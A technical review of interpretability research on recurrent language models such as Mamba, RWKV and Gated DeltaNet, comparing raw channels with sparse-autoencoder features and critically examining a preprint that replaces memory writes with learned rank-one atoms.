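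The difference in dictionary size is a simpler explanation, because a smaller dictionary has to combine more things in each entry, a problem the paper acknowledges. The SAE also reads the residual stream rather than the recurrent memory. Mamba's stream has 768 coordinates, compared with 512 in Pythia-70m, so Mamba has more room for separate features at that point in the model. The study doesn't compare dictionary features with raw channels, so it can't show which are better units.

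### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

Everyone who studies a given trained Mamba works with the same inner channels, but dictionary features also depend on how the SAE was trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this dependence in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160m, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed.

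They then paired each of the 32,768 features in one SAE with a different feature in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if pairing by detecting vector and pairing by dictionary direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42% of the features were shared. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one were missing from all the other eight. Two SAEs trained with different seeds on the much larger Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%.

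Some of the features that appeared in only one SAE were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description scored 0.865 out of 1 at identifying the passages that activate the feature, but the feature's partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated description. Any one SAE therefore misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

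The 42% differs from the 0.81 that Wang and colleagues found for two sets of SAEs on one model partly because the first is a share above a threshold and the second is an average. If 60% of features had a match of 0.98 and the rest had one of 0.55, the average would be 0.81. The type of SAE also matters. Wang and colleagues used ReLU and a penalty on the total activation. Paulo and Belrose found that such SAEs agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations. Agreement also fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training.

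Gerasimov and colleagues studied the same problem in the residual stream, where Wang and colleagues had placed their SAEs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a matching feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, about 75% did, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing features that reappeared reliably damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions referred to word fragments for 38.9% of the unstable features and 11.3% of the stable ones.

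Together, the unstable directions still spanned similar subspaces in different runs, so different SAEs had apparently learned different axes for the same part of the activation space. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle. One SAE might learn directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might learn directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. By symmetry, both have the same loss. The nearest directions in the two dictionaries have a cosine of 0.5, so no feature counts as shared, even though both dictionaries span the same plane.

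In such cases, the subspace may be a better unit than a channel or a single dictionary feature, neither of which is a natural one. How common these cases are in Mamba and RWKV is unknown, because Wang and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues all ran their SAE seed comparisons on transformers. Raw channels don't depend on an SAE's seed, but retraining the model changes them. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 1% to 5% of neurons matched across transformers with the same architecture but different training seeds.

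### Scoring channels and features on one test

The question of whether dictionary features are easier to interpret than channels needs a test within a single model. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a common one, the automated interpretability score. A language model reads passages on which a unit is active and writes a description of it. It then uses the description to predict which of M new passages activate the unit:

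score = (1/M) Σ over m of 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

The bracket is 1 if the prediction ŷₘ for passage m is right and 0 if wrong. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, guessing gives 0.5. The test applies to any unit that a researcher can label active or inactive, so it can score channels and dictionary features on the same scale.

No comparison of raw channels with SAE features appears to be available yet for a Mamba or RWKV language model. Results from transformers show why one would be useful. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), neurons in three ordinary transformers scored between 0.565 and 0.667 for interpretability, while neurons in a model trained to keep only a few active at a time scored 0.866. Training for sparsity can thus make neurons much easier to interpret without an SAE. The title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) claims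 that a transformer's own MLP units are nearly as interpretable as learned dictionaries.

Dictionary features also vary widely. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) tested features of two Gemma-2 models for token-level meaning. A feature passed if its direction raised the scores of a small group of related tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". On average, 24% of features passed in the smaller model and 26% in the larger. These shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set from the median of one layer, and a feature that fails may still have a broader meaning or help direct the model's attention. Even so, comparing a few well-chosen dictionary features with typical channels would be unfair.

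The closest thing to a same-test comparison in Mamba comes from Roy and colleagues' six-layer financial model, which predicts returns from 60 days of stock-market data. They tried to recover the state of the market (rising, falling or sideways) from different representations, using one label computed partly from data related to the model's inputs and another from separate data. The table gives the macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each state and averages the results over the three states. A perfect score is 1.

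| Representation | First label | Separate label |
|---|---|---|
| raw input data | 0.435 | 0.341 |
| Mamba's hidden vector | 0.346 | 0.334 |
| SAE features of Mamba | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| SAE features of an untrained Mamba | 0.364 | 0.314 |
| random baseline | 0.077 | 0.315 |

On the first label, the SAE features beat the hidden vector they came from. But SAE features from an untrained Mamba also beat that vector, so most of the score can't come from anything Mamba learned. On the separate label, Roy and colleagues conclude that no method beats chance. The experiment tested the whole hidden vector, not single channels, and results from a model of stock prices may not apply to language models.

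An earlier version of the same study reported a perfect score of 1.00 for the SAE features. The model in that version received some of the quantities that define the label as inputs and was also trained directly to predict the label. Removing either those inputs or that training task lowered the score to about 0.4 or less. The earlier version also found that the step sizes Δ of between 497 and 512 of the 512 inner channels in a layer differed significantly between market states. With about 200,000 samples, a standard significance test would detect a difference that explains just 0.01% of a channel's variation, so a long list of significant channels is weak evidence that any of them has a meaning. In the corrected version, the market state explained an average of about 3% of the variation in the selected channels.

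Sunku Mohan and colleagues also applied both kinds of analysis to Mamba-130m, but did not compare them on the same test. Their autoencoder compresses 768 numbers to 230 instead of learning a large dictionary, so its entries are not comparable to those of Wang and colleagues. They also identified the set of single coordinates tied to each of several facts and measured how much these sets overlap. In the first layer, sets for facts of the same relation had an average of 744 coordinates in common, which they interpreted as knowledge the facts share.

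In the first layer, the reported overlap and Jaccard similarity imply that each set contained about 756 of the 768 coordinates. Two random sets of that size would share about 744 coordinates (756² / 768), which is the number observed. The sets in the last layer were smaller. Those for facts of the same relation shared 483 coordinates, compared with about 436 expected by chance, while those for facts of different relations shared 468, compared with about 461 expected by chance. Some coordinates in the last layer may therefore be specific to a relation, but the sets in the first layer do not identify coordinates specific to any fact or relation.

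A fair test on Mamba-130m would start from the activations of one block's 1,536 inner channels after the convolution and SiLU. The researcher would train an SAE on these activations, then randomly sample channels and SAE features. The researcher would also sample channels from a randomly rotated copy of the activations and features from an SAE trained on an untrained Mamba's activations. A language model would then describe and score all four samples in the same way.

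The main difficulty is deciding when an inner channel counts as active, because it is almost never exactly zero. The researcher could set each channel's threshold so that it is active as often as a typical dictionary feature. This would make the predictions equally hard but would test only the channel's strongest responses, so the test would also need passages with weaker activations. If the channels scored higher than the rotated channels, the coordinate axes would carry meaning. If the dictionary features scored higher still, and also higher than features from the untrained model, learned directions would be the better unit for that block.

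The comparison is easier for the hidden entries of RWKV's channel mixing, which are exactly zero on most tokens. A researcher could score these entries without choosing a threshold and compare them with the features of an SAE trained on the same vector.

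## Replacing what a token writes to memory

Features of the residual stream leave out a recurrent model's memory, which carries information from one token to the next. In *WriteSAE*, a single-author preprint from May 2026, Young trained sparse autoencoders on this memory and tested their dictionary entries by inserting them into it. No independent replication appears to have been published, and no one else seems to have trained a sparse dictionary on the memory of a recurrent language model.

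Most of the experiments use the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Like the larger Qwen model that Yap steered, it has many layers of Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, designed as an improvement on Mamba-2. Each head updates its memory matrix S by

S(t) = α(t) [I − β(t) k(t) k(t)ᵀ] S(t−1) + β(t) k(t) v(t)ᵀ

where α sets the decay and β sets how strongly the head replaces what it holds under the key k with the value v. Both are between 0 and 1.

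### Atoms with the shape of a write

The write is the last term, β k vᵀ. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the key k and the value v have 128 entries each, so the write is a matrix of 16,384 numbers. But every row is a multiple of v, because the write is an outer product. For example, with β = 1, the key (1, 2) and the value (3, −1) give the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2).

A residual-stream feature can't stand in for such a matrix because its direction is a vector of residual coordinates. Passing the direction through the layer's projections doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two features are active, and that they contribute k₁ and k₂ to the key and v₁ and v₂ to the value. Leaving out the nonlinear steps and β, the write is

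(k₁ + k₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ = k₁v₁ᵀ + k₁v₂ᵀ + k₂v₁ᵀ + k₂v₂ᵀ

The two middle terms exist only because both features are present, so the write doesn't divide into one part for each feature.

Another option is to flatten the memory into a list of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary SAE on it. Each dictionary entry then has the right size, but it can be a sum of up to 128 outer products and so need not resemble anything the model writes at one token. Young therefore restricts each entry to a single outer product pᵢrᵢᵀ, called an atom, where pᵢ takes the place of the key and rᵢ the place of the value. An atom has 256 numbers. The SAE approximates the memory as

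S(t) − M ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ(t) pᵢ rᵢᵀ

where M is the average memory and aᵢ(t) is the activation of atom i, and it keeps only the 32 largest activations. Each head gets its own dictionary of 2,048 atoms, trained on the memory after each token of 5,000 web texts. In the head that Young studied most, head 4 of layer 9, only 316 atoms were ever active on the validation texts.

We have good reason to expect the features in this memory to overlap. Yang and colleagues point out that the number of values a head can store under orthogonal keys is limited to the number of entries in a key. Keys here have 128 entries, while each training text has 1,024 tokens. But the SAE learns to reconstruct the accumulated memory, not individual writes, and several of the results below may depend on that difference.

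### The replacement test

At a token where the dictionary has an active atom, Young takes the one with the largest activation, removes the model's write and inserts aᵢpᵢrᵢᵀ in its place. The model then continues as usual. The measure of damage is the KL divergence

KL = Σ p_changed · log(p_changed / p_original)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero if the change has no effect on the prediction. Young compares the result with two other runs, one that deletes the write without replacing it and one that inserts a random atom with the same activation.

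Like activation patching, the test measures an effect on the model's output, not just a correlation with the text. It also tests whether a learned pattern can partly replace the write, which deletion alone does not test.

| Model and layer | Median KL, atom | Median KL, deletion | Median KL, random atom | Atom closer than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
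| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

Across the three Gated DeltaNet layers, replacing the write with the atom worked better than deleting it at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. The 1,851 positions in layer 9 came from only eight atoms, which Young picked as examples. But a broader test of 87 atoms in the same head averaged 89.8%, and results were similar in the layer's other heads. The Mamba-2 figure covers 100 atoms and 2,500 positions in one head.

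### How much of the write an atom replaces

Beating deletion is a low bar. Suppose that the damage grows with the squared distance between the model's write and whatever replaces it, and that the write has length 1. Deletion then leaves a squared distance of 1. An atom with activation a, at an angle to the write whose cosine is c, leaves

1 + a² − 2ac

This is below 1 whenever a is less than 2c. With a = 0.2 and c = 0.26, it is 0.936, so the atom does better on this measure even though it reduces the squared distance by only 6%.

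The median divergences are more informative. In layer 9, the divergence with the atom is 37% of that with deletion, so the atom recovers much of what deletion loses. The figure is 60% in Mamba-2 and more than 70% in layers 1 and 17. In another analysis of layer 9, using the atom changed the model's top prediction at about 40% of positions, while deletion changed it at 63% to 70%. Replacing a write with an atom is usually better than deleting it, but the atom is often a poor substitute.

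It is also unclear whether atoms succeed by resembling the write. In the broader test, 26 atoms had a negative median cosine with the writes at their positions. According to the formula, such an atom should usually do worse than deletion, yet these 26 won at 91.5% of positions. In Mamba-2, an atom's cosine did not correlate with its win rate. Later tokens may read only part of each write, and the overall cosine may not reflect how closely an atom matches that part.

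The deletion baseline could also favour the atoms in Gated DeltaNet. Before writing, the model erases some of what it holds under the current key. Young's deletion removes the new value but doesn't undo the erasure, which leaves a gap. An atom learned from typical memories might fill part of that gap without containing anything specific to the current token. Skipping both the erasure and the write would test this, as would inserting the model's average write. Mamba-2 doesn't erase in this way, so the gap can't explain its result, but the Mamba-2 experiment also lacks a comparison with the average write.

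A comparison with an ordinary SAE on the flattened memory supports the same conclusion. Young replaced the write with the single outer product that best approximates this SAE's reconstruction of the whole memory. In layer 9, this replacement beat deletion at 91.36% of positions, and the atom did so at 91.25%. A pattern that summarizes the whole memory can therefore pass the test as often as an atom. In an earlier run on Mamba-2, the atom did clearly better, with 82.9% against 76.3%.

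The size of the effects needs independent confirmation. In the table, deleting one write in one head of layer 9 gives a median divergence of 1.09, which is a large change in the prediction. For one atom in the same head, the preprint reports that deletion gives a median of 0.0005. It also reports that deleting every activation of the 222 atoms most similar to the model's writes increased the average loss by only 0.005 bits per token. Young does not explain why the first effect is large and the other two are small.

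### The shape of Mamba-2's write

In Dao and Gu's equations for Mamba-2, each token adds the outer product of B and x, scaled by Δ, to a head's memory. Yang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues write the update the same way, and only its decay is diagonal. Young, however, describes both the write, Δ · diag(B) · x, and the atoms for Mamba-2 as diagonal. Young's formula also can't work as written, because a head of Mamba-2-370M has 64 inner channels and 128 state dimensions, and a 128 by 128 diagonal matrix can't multiply a vector of 64 numbers.

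An atom for Mamba-2 should therefore be the outer product of a vector with 128 entries and one with 64. A diagonal matrix with more than one nonzero entry is not an outer product. For example, the rows (3, 0) and (0, −2) are not multiples of each other, so no single token could write them. If the atoms were diagonal, the test inserted something that the model could not have written from a single token.

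The experiment seems to have used the right shape after all, since the appendices describe the random control for Mamba-2 as an outer product and list the atoms' rank as 1. Young has published the code, so readers should be able to check.

If the atoms were outer products, the 88.1% figure still holds, but Young's explanation of the differences between architectures fails. The atoms that best matched the model's writes had a median cosine of 0.262 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 0.0575 in Mamba-2, and Young attributes the gap to Mamba-2's diagonal write. But both models write outer products, so the gap must have another cause, perhaps the decay or how the SAEs were trained. Young's measurements also fit the explanation poorly, since GLA (gated linear attention), which the preprint also classes as diagonal, had a median cosine of 0.110, higher than the 0.085 of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

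### Conflicting statements about RWKV-7

The comparison with the flattened SAE also covered one head of an RWKV-7 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The atom and the flattened SAE each beat deletion at less than half of the 6,591 positions (45.3% and 47.8%). Yet Young concludes that learned atoms beat deletion "at population scale" in both Mamba-2 and RWKV-7. The test of 100 atoms supports this for Mamba-2, but Young reports no such test for RWKV-7. Young notes in an appendix that both methods do about as well as deletion in this head, but doesn't explain why or reconcile this with the conclusion.

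A mismatch in shape is one possible cause. Young calls RWKV-7's write rank two, meaning a sum of two outer products. In the equations of Peng and colleagues, RWKV-7 adds only one outer product to the memory, but the removal under its separate key is another. Gated DeltaNet erases and writes under the same key, so the two steps combine into one:

S(t) = α S(t−1) + β k [v − α S(t−1)ᵀ k]ᵀ

RWKV-7's write therefore has rank two only if it includes the removal. Young's test on Gated DeltaNet replaced only the added term and left the removal unchanged. If the write is defined that way, RWKV-7's write also has rank one. The preprint doesn't make clear which definition the RWKV-7 test used.

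Scaling may also have contributed to the failure of RWKV-7's atoms. According to the caption for this comparison, replacements had the same overall size as the model's write. In Gated DeltaNet, one atom with its own activation beat deletion at more than 90% of positions, but when Young enlarged it to the size of the write, it produced about 13 times the divergence of deletion. However, the Gated DeltaNet figure in this comparison matches the one from the main test, which used the atoms' own activations, so Young may not have enlarged the atoms here.

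### Failures with good reconstructions

The test also failed in a larger model of the same family. In one head of Qwen3.5-4B, atoms beat deletion at 48% of 600 positions. The SAE had a lower reconstruction error than the smaller model's SAE, so Young argues that insufficient training did not cause the failure.

DeltaNet, an older design, erases and writes like Gated DeltaNet but has no decay. Young found six atoms in one head with a median cosine of 0.997 to the model's writes. But in the replacement test on that head, atoms beat deletion at only 48.3% of 395 positions. Young's explanation is that without decay the memory reflects all earlier writes, so the atoms capture the average direction of those writes rather than the current write.

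An atom with the right direction can still have the wrong activation for replacing a write. Suppose ten tokens have each written an amount of 1 along the same direction and nothing has decayed. The memory holds 10 along this direction, so an accurate SAE gives the atom an activation of 10. Replacing the latest write with the atom causes an error of 9, whereas deleting the write causes an error of only 1. A dictionary trained on the writes themselves would avoid this problem. Young suggests a training objective that takes the direction of the writes into account.

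Atoms also depend heavily on the SAE's random seed. Fewer than 1% reappeared in a second training run with a cosine above 0.9. This threshold is stricter than the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used for residual-stream features. It is stricter still if it applies to whole atoms, because the cosine between two outer products is the product of the cosines of their sides, so two atoms whose sides each match at 0.9 have a cosine of only 0.81. Even so, the rate is too low to treat a single atom as a reproducible unit of the model's memory. The share of atoms that resemble the model's writes was more stable across seeds.

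### Predicting and changing the output

Young also gives a formula for how much an atom added to memory changes the score of a later token. It multiplies three factors: how much of the atom remains by then, how strongly the model reads it, and how closely its output matches the token's row in the final scoring matrix. In layer 9 of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the formula explained 98% of the variation in the measured changes. In Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B, it was less accurate than always predicting the average change.

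Even the 98% is weaker evidence than it seems. According to the main text, the formula has no fitted parameters, but according to an appendix, the first factor comes from a separate fit for each combination of prompt, atom and token. With so many fitted numbers, a close match is expected. In a test on single memory positions, the formula predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but its predicted sizes correlated at only 0.16 with the measured ones.

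Young then used the formula to steer generation. For each target token, he computed a direction that should raise its score and wrote it into memory at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own write. The model initially ranked only two of the eight targets between 100th and 1,000th. Those two appeared in all 300 of their continuations, compared with a third without the edit. The other six started much lower and never appeared. The directions came from the model's output weights, so the result doesn't test the learned atoms.

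The same edit had no effect on generation in Mamba-2 across 3,600 trials. Paulo and colleagues did steer the original Mamba by adding mean differences to its memory, so the failure may be specific to Young's formula.

A test on Qwen3.5-4B does use learned features of the memory. Young amplified the ten features in each head of layer 9 that were most specific to sentence boundaries. The number of line breaks per 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2, while amplifying random features twice as much raised it to 19.0. A similar attempt with proper-noun features in another layer did not change how many capitalized words the model produced.

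There is little evidence about what single atoms mean. Young describes one that is active at punctuation next to list numbers and another on fragments of newly introduced names. These are selected examples, and the preprint doesn't test whether such descriptions predict an atom's activity on new text. For a third atom, Young identified the next token whose probability depended most on the writes at that atom's positions. Deleting those writes lowered the token's log probability by a median of 0.116, but the model ranked the token only about 68,000th before the deletion.

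### Keeping only the strongest channels

Young compares atoms with deletion, random patterns and other learned dictionaries, but not with channels. The missing control is to keep only the strongest channels of the model's own write. At each position, a researcher would keep the m entries of the key and the m entries of the value with the largest absolute values, set the rest to zero, and insert

β k_m v_mᵀ

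in place of the full write. This is still an outer product, so it fits into the memory just as an atom does. With m = 1, it changes a single entry of the memory matrix. With m = 128, it is the original write.

This control matters because, by a rough calculation, a few of the write's own channels would resemble it at least as closely as the atoms do. If the entries of the key and value were independent and normally distributed, keeping the strongest six of 128 on each side would give a cosine of about 0.26 with the full write, which is the median for the best-matching atoms in Qwen3.5-0.8B. In Mamba-2, keeping only the strongest entry on each side would give about 0.08, compared with 0.0575 for the best-matching atoms. But cosine was a poor guide to success in Young's tests, so only the replacement test can show whether the channels work as well as the atoms.

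The strongest channels have an advantage over atoms because their values come from the write they replace, whereas an atom is fixed in advance except for its activation. So even if the channels beat the atoms, showing that they are meaningful would also require the random-rotation control that the pruning studies lack, applied here to the key and the value at the same m.

The closest evidence is from work on compression. *SPARE* (2026) reports that removing coordinates has limitations as a way to shrink the memory of such models, and instead projects the memory onto a smaller space. This suggests that directions are better than channels for storing a whole memory compactly, but what each token writes could still depend on a few channels that differ from token to token.

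Gated DeltaNet may not be the best place to look for meaningful channels. Its α and β are single numbers for each head, so the recurrence treats all key channels alike and all value channels alike. According to *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), Gated DeltaNet-2 has separate erase and write gates for individual channels. Running the control on both designs would show whether gating each channel separately makes single channels more important.
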